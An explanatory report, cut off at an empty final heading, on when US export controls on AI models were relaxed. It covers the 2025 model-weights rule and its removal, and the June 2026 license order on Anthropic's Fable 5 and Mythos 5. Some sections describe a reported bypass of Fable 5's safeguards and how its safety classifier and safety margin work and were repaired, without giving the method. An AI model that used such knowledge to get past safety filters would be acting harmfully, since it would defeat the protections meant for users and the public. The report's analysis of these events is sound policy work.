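# When and why governments relax export controls on dual-use AI models

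## How export controls work and what counts as relaxing one

An export control is a legal rule that requires government permission before an item leaves a country or reaches a foreign person. Many export controls cover dual-use items, which are goods, software and knowledge with both civilian and military or otherwise harmful uses, such as satellites, encryption software and computer chips. Governments often loosen these rules later. The United States has twice imposed export controls on AI models and withdrew them both times. In January 2025 it issued a rule on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but it never enforced the rule and formally removed it in November 2026. On 12 June 2026 it ordered the AI company Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign person access to two of its models, and it withdrew the order on 30 June.

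### Two agencies and two lists

The American system dates from the early Cold War and divides exports between two departments. The State Department licenses munitions, as defined by its Munitions List, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. The Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), licenses dual-use items under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Diffie and Landau (2000) point out in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that the munitions category includes many things that are neither explosive nor dangerous, and that after the Second World War it included all cryptography.

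Diffie and Landau attribute the greater severity of munitions controls over Commerce Department controls to their different purposes. Blocking every sale of vehicles, aircraft or copying machines that might help a foreign army would leave little international trade. The Commerce Department therefore weighs military risk against foreign availability, which means that buyers can get a comparable item from sources the control does not reach, in enough quantity to make the control ineffective. Under the munitions law, officials may bar an export they consider imprudent even if the buyer can get the same thing elsewhere.

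Procedure widened the gap between State and Commerce controls, at least in the 1990s. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), Commerce had to decide within 120 days and needed a specific reason to refuse a license, such as a high likelihood that the goods would end up in a proscribed country. Exporters could also seek judicial review of its decisions. State had no deadline, could refuse a license on the general ground of the national interest, and was not subject to judicial review. These differences explain why exporters of encryption fought so hard over which department would handle their products. Congress has since given the Commerce rules a new statutory basis, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so these details apply to the 1990s.

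A control by one country does little if its allies sell the same item. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls through a committee called COCOM. The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded it in 1996, and about forty states now use it to agree on common lists of arms and dual-use items. Each state then writes the lists into its own law and decides its own license applications.

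### From the control list to the license

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains in *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* that, with certain exclusions, everything in the United States and everything of American origin abroad is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS also keeps the Commerce Control List, on which every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Many entries define items by performance, such as how fast a chip computes. Items that are subject to the EAR but have no list entry are classed as EAR99. BIS can also list an item temporarily while it decides on a permanent classification. Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a license depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for.

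When an export needs a license, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which judges the application under a stated policy. That policy may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or a case-by-case review. A license exception is a standing permission to export without applying, provided certain conditions are met. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) gives an example in which a company could export certain encryption software for use in a cloud-based store, once BIS had classified it, to non-government users anywhere except Sudan, Syria, Iran, Cuba and North Korea.

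End-use and end-user rules apply whether or not an item is on the control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary says that nobody may export an item subject to the EAR to defined nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons activities without the Bureau's authorization. An ordinary pump may therefore need a license for one customer but not for another.

BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it an is-informed letter. The company then needs a license for the exports named in the letter, and the requirement takes effect without a public rule or comment period. Under regulations from 2001, the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, could already notify a single exporter where it found an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to nuclear activities. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that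 BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China before it sent one to Anthropic.

Published software and technical documents are outside the EAR, so exporting them requires no license. Material counts as published if anyone can obtain it and pass it on without restriction, for instance from a public website. Regulators can narrow this exclusion, and the Bureau of Industry and Security already makes exceptions for some published encryption software and for files that let a machine tool produce firearm parts.

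Under the deemed-export rule, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The State Department is stricter. It counts the release as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. The University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* says the BIS rule does not apply to lawful permanent U.S. residents or people with protected status under immigration law.

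### What there is to control in an AI model

Suppose an engineer who works in California, an Indian citizen on a temporary visa, downloads the weights of one AI model and sends questions to another that runs on its developer's servers. A government could restrict what she does by controlling the weights, her access to the hosted model, the answers she receives, or the chips that do the computing.

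If the model she downloads is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download it, the exclusion for published material applies and she needs no license. For this reason, the 2025 rule excluded published open-weight models, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff explained in *The Parting Blow*, although the rule could cover some models that developers derived from them. If the model is closed-weight and its weights are on the control list, her download is a deemed export to India, even though the file never leaves California.

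The 2025 rule, reproduced in the legal archive AGORA as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), required a license to export listed model weights to any country. It exempted deemed exports to permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or eighteen allied countries and territories. On paper, a foreign engineer on the permanent staff of an American laboratory could therefore have opened the weights without a license, but a short-term visitor could not. The exemption would not have covered the engineer if she had flown to Bangalore with the weights on a laptop, because that would have been an actual export. Since 19 November 2026, the list has had no entry for model weights, so downloading them requires a license only if an end-use rule or a letter from BIS says so.

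The engineer's questions to the hosted model are a harder case, because the weights stay on the server and she receives only text. In an advisory opinion on rented computing power, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) reasoned that the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user, so the service was not subject to the EAR and the provider did not have to ask customers their nationality. Five years later the Bureau applied the same reasoning to people who use a program in the cloud without downloading it. The later opinion is the closer precedent for AI, since the earlier one concerned customers who ran their own programs and data on the provider's computers. Under either opinion, the engineer could query the model without a license.

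The June 2026 order rested on the opposite view and treated access to a model as an export. The law firm Mayer Brown called this a novel step for BIS in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Both Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein point to a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give BIS power over remote access, and infer that Congress thought BIS lacked it. The bill is reasonable evidence of that, though legislators also pass bills to settle doubts about whether a power already exists.

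The model's answers may also be subject to export controls. In the 2014 opinion, BIS found no export of software but added that "there may be export of technology". The EAR define technology broadly, as information for developing, producing or using an item. Rozenshtein argues that if the engineer asks for working attack code and the model supplies it, that text could itself count as controlled technology. Whom a control affects depends on whether it targets weights, outputs or access. A rule on closed weights mainly affects a developer's foreign staff and hardly affects its customers. A rule on outputs applies only to certain questions and depends on filters that can recognize them. A rule on access shuts out every foreign user, including those who want help with ordinary tasks such as spreadsheets.

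The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can regulate some remote use through controls on chips, without treating each session as an export. The engineer's questions run on processors in the United States, which nobody has exported. For data centers abroad, the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a license requirement for exporters who know that a data center will supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of the chips' combined capacity. The requirement also applies when a data center takes on such customers after the chips have arrived.

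### What counts as a relaxation

A relaxation is any official act that allows an export that previously required a license or was refused. Some relaxations change the rules. BIS can remove an item from the list, as it did with model weights, or raise a threshold, which exempts everything below the new one. The 2025 entry for weights had a threshold that could rise without further action, because it excluded any model trained with less computation than a developer would need to match the best published model. BIS can also create a license exception, or the government can move an item to a less strict agency, as it did in 1996 when it moved most cryptography from State to Commerce. Diffie and Landau note that the officials who handled the licenses moved too, which led observers to expect a change more of form than of substance.

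Other relaxations leave the license requirement in the regulations but change how it operates. Officials can soften the review policy, as BIS did in January 2026 when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China. They can also suspend a rule. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by those companies. Two months later it suspended that change for a year, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. When BIS has acted by letter, it can withdraw the letter, as in the Anthropic case, or exempt some recipients first.

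The least clear-cut way to relax a control is to announce that it won't be enforced. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the weights rule, the head of BIS told officials not to enforce it, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The provision on model weights was still in the official text of the regulations on 7 April 2026. In June of that year, Rozenshtein wrote that President Trump had "immediately rescinded" the rule, which was true of its effect from May 2025 but not of its legal status. The difference matters to a company's lawyers because a promise not to enforce a rule is easier to reverse than a repeal.

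A control can lapse because its legal basis expires, which may look like relaxation. The statute behind the Commerce rules expired in 1994, but the President kept the license requirements in force by executive order, according to the National Research Council. A suspension can also lapse, which restores the control.

People may also evade a control. If the engineer carries listed weights to India without permission, that is an export no official has allowed. Evasion can lead to tighter rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the November controls as a way to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around chip restrictions.

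Finally, a government may replace one control with another. The November 2026 rule is a relaxation for model weights because it removed their list entry without adding another. For chips, the answer depends on the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repealed a worldwide license requirement and imposed a new one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for companies based in the United States. A seller to a French firm was freed from an unenforced requirement, while a seller to a Malaysian firm went from an unenforced requirement to one that BIS intends to enforce, which in practice is a tightening. The only reliable test is to compare what the law required and what officials did for a particular export before and after the change.

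Governments and exporters have offered five main reasons for relaxing a control: domestic firms are losing sales to foreign competitors; others abroad already have the item or soon will; the control is impossible to enforce; it keeps useful tools from people who defend against attacks; or another government will give something in return. Several of these reasons often appear in the same case, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed.

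## The control on AI model weights, from 2025 to its removal in November 2026

In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the control on weights in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned chips, for which it introduced a worldwide license requirement. A shorter part added model weights to the Commerce Control List under a new entry, ECCN 4E091. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May.

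BIS chose to control weights because they are the part of a model that outsiders can't easily replace. Architectures and supporting code are often public or open to reverse engineering, but new weights for an advanced model take thousands of chips and several months to produce. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove a developer's safeguards. A leak is very hard to reverse because anyone can copy the file. BIS gave the example of a terrorist organization that, after obtaining the weights once, could use all of the model's abilities permanently. Hosted access carries less of this risk, and BIS placed no new restrictions on it.

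### What the entry covered

The entry applied to closed-weight models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations. Developers had to count fine-tuning as well as the original training, but not collecting and preparing data. If several unpublished models had generated the data for more than a tenth of the training, the developer also had to count the operations used to train the largest of them.

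The number of operations used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do. BIS called it a reasonable proxy because more computation generally improves performance when the architecture stays the same, and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations partly because it thought a lower one would fail, since models below that level were already on servers around the world and foreign developers offered them too. Government experts expected the generation of models above the threshold to make dangerous activities considerably easier.

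Open-weight models were exempt at any size. BIS knew of none above the threshold and judged the best of them weaker than the best closed models. It also thought their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being, and mentioned small companies that had built translation tools on them and independent groups that studied AI safety.

A company could train an open model further and keep the result private without bringing it under the control, as long as the extra training stayed within a limit. The list entry set the limit at 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of a benchmark figure explained below, whichever was higher. The rule's preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, apparently a drafting error.

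### Who could receive the weights

Exporting listed weights required a license for every destination, but a license exception covered companies headquartered in the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Ireland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Sweden, Norway, Denmark or Finland. These companies could hold the weights anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

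The exception came with security conditions, which are set out in the copy of the rule in AGORA. Companies had to keep the weights on dedicated devices that held no other organization's data, vet staff with access to the data center, and limit how fast information could leave through each connection to the model. If someone could still copy out the weights within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow, well-secured interface. Companies had until January 2026 to meet these conditions.

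Suppose an American developer wanted to run its newest closed model in Mumbai to give Indian customers faster answers. It could store the weights in its own secure data center there without a license, but it needed a license to give them to an Indian cloud company, and BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial. The same rule applied to Polish and Swiss companies, because neither country was on the list.

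The rule is less clear about companies from the listed countries that could not use the exception, for example because their data centers did not meet the security conditions. One passage of the explanatory text describes a presumption of denial for every application involving weights, and another describes a presumption of approval for the listed countries. The binding text calls for denial only for companies based elsewhere.

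BIS also claimed authority over weights that no American had ever handled. Under a foreign direct product rule, weights above the threshold were subject to the EAR if a developer abroad had trained them on chips or servers that were subject to the EAR. BIS believed that nobody could train such a model without advanced chips, and it had found many foreign developers using chips made with American technology. A Swiss laboratory that trained a large closed model in Zurich on such chips would therefore have needed the US government's permission to send the weights to a company in Brazil. Fine-tuning the model afterwards on other hardware would not have removed this requirement.

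### A threshold tied to open models

The 10²⁶ figure was only a minimum. A note to the entry excluded any model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. The calculation had to assume the most efficient published training methods. The effective threshold was whichever was larger, 10²⁶ or the number of operations needed to match that model, so it could "float upwards", in the words of ArentFox Schiff, as open models improved.

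Alder and Birch are hypothetical closed models, trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ and 6 × 10²⁶ operations respectively. The table tracks them through a year in which other developers release two stronger open models.

| Date | N, operations needed to match the best open model | Effective threshold | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.5 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ | Controlled | Controlled |
| June | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ | Free | Controlled |
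| December | 7 × 10²⁶ | 7 × 10²⁶ | Free | Free |

Suppose that in September a researcher publishes a training method that matches June's open model with only 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If N fell to that figure, Alder would be controlled again. BIS ruled this out by adding that N should not decrease with algorithmic improvements, so a model released from control would stay uncontrolled. The allowance for models derived from open ones, which is a quarter of N, would also grow, from the minimum of 0.25 × 10²⁶ operations in January to 0.75 × 10²⁶ in June.

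The provision existed because someone who can download a strong model has little reason to steal a weaker one, so controlling the weaker one burdens its developer and protects nothing. But the note compared models by the number of operations used to train them, which doesn't always match their ability. In June, Alder would be free of the control even if secret techniques had made it better than every open model.

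The opposite error is also possible. Suppose June's open model is as good as Birch, but its developers have published a method that can match it with only 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations. The effective threshold then stays at 10²⁶, and both Alder and Birch need licenses even though anyone can download an equally good model. The sentence about algorithmic improvements plainly means that an existing figure must not fall, though a lawyer might have argued that it prevents this result. The explanatory text supports the developer, since it describes the excluded models as those "less powerful" than the best open one. Companies could classify their own models using official guidance or ask BIS for a ruling, which would have made sense in a case like this.

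The time a leading model would have stayed under control depends on how far open models lag behind it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that lag at three months on average. If the operations needed to train a model had risen in step with its ability, the control would have delayed exports of each new generation by about that long. Even a short delay was consistent with BIS's stated aim of a staged release, in which the government and developers would have time to study each generation's risks and prepare safeguards before the weights spread.

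### From non-enforcement to removal

The Trump administration abandoned the rule before anyone had to comply with it. Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffery Kessler issued the order not to enforce it on 13 May 2025, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The rescission was still only a plan, despite that title. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported that BIS would publish a rescission notice and issue a replacement "in the future".

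The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that the rule would hold back American innovation and damage relations with countries in a lower tier. The risk-analysis firm Kharon reported that BIS also called the rule's requirements for companies "burdensome". Industry and allied governments also protested, according to Morrison Foerster. These objections fit the chip controls better than the control on weights. Four months earlier, BIS had observed that developers kept their most advanced closed weights to themselves anyway, which suggests that few exports were at stake. It had also estimated that the whole rule, including the chip controls, would add only 800 submissions to its workload, though that figure leaves out the cost of securing data centers. The diplomatic complaint has some force for weights, because the same list of favored countries determined who could receive them.

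The replacement took a year and a half. BIS first planned to rescind only "portions" of the 2025 rule and put a more streamlined framework in its place. According to the blog Chemical Facility Security News, BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 (*BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB*, 2026) and withdrew the draft about two weeks later (*BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). 4E091 remained on the list throughout this time.

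The entry for weights could last that long without a decision because it had no expiry date and would stay in force until somebody repealed it. Some other entries are temporary and lapse after a year unless BIS renews them or moves the item to a permanent entry. BIS used this temporary type in January 2020 for software designed to train neural networks to find objects in geospatial images, such as satellite photographs, and required a license for every destination except Canada.

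The Bureau of Industry and Security repealed the 2025 rule on 19 November 2026, in an interim final rule mainly about the remote use of chips. In the summary, the bureau presented the repeal as a formality, noting that the 2025 rule "has never been enforced" and that the new text formalized the decision of May 2025. The summary gives no separate reason for dropping the control on weights. In the press release, the bureau attributed the new rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council and did not mention weights. Neither document contains a finding that advanced weights had become safe to export or that open models had made the control pointless.

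Two parts of the 2025 rule survived, according to Morrison Foerster, and both concern chips. One is a license exception that lets private companies outside China and other embargoed countries receive advanced chips to develop, manufacture or store them, but not to train models. The other extends American jurisdiction worldwide to foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. An American developer now needs a license to supply a Malaysian company with advanced chips, but usually not to supply it with the weights of the most capable closed model. In 2025 BIS had wanted to control both, reasoning that a hostile government could either steal weights or use chips to train its own model.

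### Whether the repeal was a relaxation

This case fits the definition of a relaxation awkwardly, as the earlier example of the Indian cloud company shows. In March 2025 the American developer could freely send the company the weights because the compliance date had not arrived. In June 2025 the regulations required a license that BIS would presumably have denied, but officials had orders not to enforce the requirement. By December 2026 only the general rules on end uses and end users still applied.

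The November 2026 repeal meets the definition of a relaxation because it allowed an export that had formally required a license for eighteen months. It changed little in practice, except that developers no longer had to rely on a promise that the requirement would not be enforced. BIS's May 2025 announcement had a larger practical effect but fits the definition less well, because exporters did not yet have to comply when BIS made it, and the license requirement still took effect two days later.

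Even the announcement's legal status was open to dispute. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, six months later to determine whether the press release was itself a rule. Meanwhile, companies had to judge how much risk they ran by ignoring a regulation that had not been repealed.

It makes sense to count the episode as a relaxation in law but not in practice, because BIS never enforced the license requirement. That limits its value as a precedent, since it can't be used to judge whether the control would have kept weights from hostile governments or what it would have cost American developers.

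## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models and its withdrawal

Unlike the rule on weights, the order against Anthropic took effect immediately. The company received it on 12 June 2026 and within hours shut down two models for all customers worldwide. The Commerce Department partly lifted the order on 26 June and withdrew it on 30 June. Officials set out these decisions in letters to the company but did not publish the evaluations behind them, so their reasons are much less clear than their actions.

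### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong filters against misuse, especially cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, an invitation-only program for organizations that defend software and networks. An earlier Mythos model had been in limited use since April. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through the program in early June.

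Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* lists the US government among those who spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards before its launch. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had also approved the release.

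No rule required such approval. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for developers to show advanced models to the government before release. The law firm Spencer Fane points out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing". Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on Anthropic, after the government learned of a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

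Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, 12 June. It required a license to export either model to any destination or to give any foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, access to either model. It threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. Spencer Fane, which later represented a customer suing the government, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. American users could lawfully keep using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone and left its others running.

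Talks began almost immediately. Anthropic's technical staff met officials virtually every day, and on 15 June senior members went to the Commerce Department in Washington. The order's text became public on 16 June, when Bloomberg published it. On 18 June, four members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether officials had first given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and what criteria would lead him to rescind the order. They requested a reply by 26 June.

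### Partial permission, withdrawal and return

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, addressing the letter to Tom Brown, a co-founder and the company's chief compute officer. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported the letter. Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to the organizations named in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. The annex listed more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

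Read literally, this permission only let listed companies give their foreign staff access to the model without a license. An Indian engineer at a listed electricity company, for example, could now use Mythos 5, but an unlisted company still needed a license for such an employee. The order had applied to foreign persons, so an American company whose staff were all American had never needed a license. The list mattered more in practice, because Anthropic turned the model back on only for organizations that the government had approved.

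Lutnick did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. Anthropic's foreign engineers could therefore work with Mythos 5 again but still needed a license for Fable 5, even though it was the version with more safeguards. The distinction makes sense only if officials cared more about who could reach a model than about how well its filters worked. Mythos 5 would go to a short list of known organizations, while Fable 5 would be available to anyone with an account.

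The rest of the order lasted four more days. On Tuesday, 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models in a letter to Anthropic and announced the decision on X. He wrote that the Commerce Department could reimpose a license requirement if circumstances changed or if the company broke its commitments, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

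The table compares what Lutnick's letters required with what Anthropic offered its customers.

| Period | License requirement under the letters | Customers with access |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | None | Fable 5: general public. Mythos 5: a small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | Both models, for all foreign persons | None |
| 26 to 30 June | Fable 5: all foreign persons. Mythos 5: all foreign persons except staff of approved organizations and of Anthropic | Mythos 5: approved US organizations |
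| From 1 July | None | Fable 5: general public. Mythos 5: approved US organizations |

Anthropic did not regain a free choice of customers for Mythos 5 when the license requirement ended. On 30 June it said it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to the wider group of American and foreign Glasswing partners, although it could by then lawfully have supplied most of them without asking. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) concluded that the company was back in the position it held before the order. That is accurate for Fable 5, but it overlooks the foreign partners still waiting for Mythos 5.

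### The legal grounds and why lawyers doubted them

Lutnick issued the order as an is-informed letter that cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for particular exports because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Diversion means an item reaches a user or serves a purpose the government has not approved.

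Each provision supports only part of what Lutnick ordered. Section 744.22(b) allows a private letter with immediate effect, but it applies to military intelligence in a limited set of countries. Section 4817 has no such limit, but Congress set a procedure for using it. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power.

The four members of Congress asked, among other things, whether the department had gone through the interagency review and public notice that section 4817(b)(2)(B) requires before it identified the models as an emerging technology. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that no interagency review had taken place and that none was needed, because is-informed letters, unlike license applications, do not require sign-off from other departments (S&P Global, 2026). That may be a sufficient answer for section 744.22(b),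 which provides for such letters, but it doesn't explain why the department could skip the procedure in section 4817.

Lawyers also objected to the order's worldwide scope. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS usually sends is-informed letters about sales to particular customers. Here the department used a provision about military intelligence in a few countries to shut out users such as a Canadian programmer or a Japanese bank. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds. The department could reply that a ban limited to China and Russia would not stop their intelligence services from opening accounts through companies in friendly countries. Lutnick did not make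 that argument in the letter. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, he also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

A third difficulty is that it is unclear what the department controlled. The January 2025 rule had covered a model's weights. Lutnick's letter covered "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", and Mayer Brown thought this might be the first time the department had treated a model itself as controlled technology. If a model is technology under the EAR, it should help someone develop, produce or use another controlled item, but Lutnick named none. He also had to assume that letting a person query a model releases the model to them, which contradicts the advisory opinions on cloud services that BIS had published since 2009.

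The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic had a plausible defense under the exclusion for published software, since the public already had wide access to Fable 5. This defense looks weaker than the objections to the order's scope, because users could obtain only Fable 5's answers, not the model itself.

The essay also treats ECCN 4E091, the list entry for model weights, as rescinded in May 2025, although it was still in the regulations. If the model behind Fable 5 was above the entry's threshold, exporting its weights already formally required a license. That requirement would have been of little use to Lutnick, because the entry did not restrict hosted access and officials had orders not to enforce it. Mayer Brown suggested that in future BIS instead use its temporary list category to publish the technical features that make a model a concern, so that every developer could tell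 whether its models were affected.

Rozenshtein, writing on 15 June before the text of the order was public, called its legal framework at least "facially plausible". He thought the case for a ban on all foreign access depended on whether Anthropic's filters worked. He could only guess which provisions Lutnick had cited, so his judgment concerned export control law in general. Most of the more specific objections came from lawyers who wrote after the letter was public.

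### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with developers in Canada, sued the government in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. The company, an Anthropic customer, said it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, on which it had built its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It asked the court to vacate the order and stop the government from enforcing it.

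Legion mainly argued that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under the statute, partly because using a hosted model is not an export. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has excluded from the President's emergency economic powers. An obvious problem with the second argument is that Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act, and the regulations under that act contain no equivalent exclusion, according to the Harvard Law Review essay.

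No court ruled on the order. Legion dropped its case once Anthropic had restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The department withdrew the order but did not give up its claim to the power behind it. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary system.

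### The new classifier

The main technical change between the order and its withdrawal was a new classifier for Fable 5. A classifier here is a smaller AI system that monitors a user's exchange with the main model and blocks requests or answers that look dangerous. When one is blocked in Fable 5, the user sees a notice, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past the filter will reach only material that was unlikely to do harm. It calls this a safety margin, and it had made the margin for Fable 5 larger than for any earlier model. The company said that the breach described in the Amazon report reached material within this margin but not the dangerous material beyond it. By that account, the safeguards had largely worked as designed, but the company still worked with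 the government to train a classifier to close the gap.

Anthropic reported that the new classifier blocks the method described in the report in over 99% of cases. In the rest, it said, the model may answer, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The figure measures the repair of one known weakness and is little evidence of how well the classifier would block methods that nobody has reported yet. Anthropic also wrote that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such methods.

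Anthropic said that the new classifier also flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and that the company would refine it over the following weeks. A programmer who asks for help with an ordinary bug may now get an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave no figure for these errors, so nobody outside the company can weigh them against the classifier's benefits.

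The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests advanced models, examined the safeguards in place before and after the repair. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". This is the best evidence that a government body found the repaired model acceptable. But because the assessment also covers the original safeguards, it can't by itself explain why officials lifted the order. If those safeguards were already that strong on 12 June, either the government was concerned about something else or the officials who issued the order judged the same safeguards differently.

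### Where the two accounts conflict

In the government's 12 June letter, Lutnick referred to military-intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave an account with a different emphasis. In Rozenshtein's summary of that account, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic showed that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Sacks said the method could make a cyber weapon operable and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

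Anthropic said on 12 June that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. The company had seen a demonstration, which it thought revealed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find, and it called the order a misunderstanding. After two more weeks of work with the government and Amazon, it still held that the method had exposed none of the abilities that made Mythos dangerous.

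The sharpest factual dispute is therefore over how serious the bypass was. Both sides relied on a report that has not been published, so outsiders can only compare their descriptions of it. Anthropic's description is more detailed because it names the models on which the company repeated the findings, but Anthropic also had an obvious interest in the result. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company's position.

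It is also unclear whether Anthropic had a chance to act before the order. The company did not mention any earlier request in its statement of 12 June. Bove cites a Politico report that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. That supports part of Sacks's account, in which Anthropic rejected both alternatives, repairing the model and withdrawing it, but resisting withdrawal does not show that the company refused a repair.

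Officials and Anthropic's side also described the government's evaluation differently. Members of the House committee asked Kessler about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He would neither confirm nor deny the report, and said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the body responsible for such assessments. He did not say what CAISI had concluded before 12 June. The only reported CAISI verdict is a favorable one, relayed by Anthropic, and the person close to the company says the government had approved Fable 5 days before Lutnick restricted it.

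According to Semafor's sources, officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners whose links to China were too close, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. This concern fits the wording of the letters better than a fault in Fable 5's filters does. It is an ordinary diversion risk, in which a trusted recipient might pass on what it receives, and it would help explain why the 26 June list contained only American institutions. But Anthropic did not mention the concern in its accounts of the dispute, and it is not known how much it influenced the decision.

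### Why the order ended

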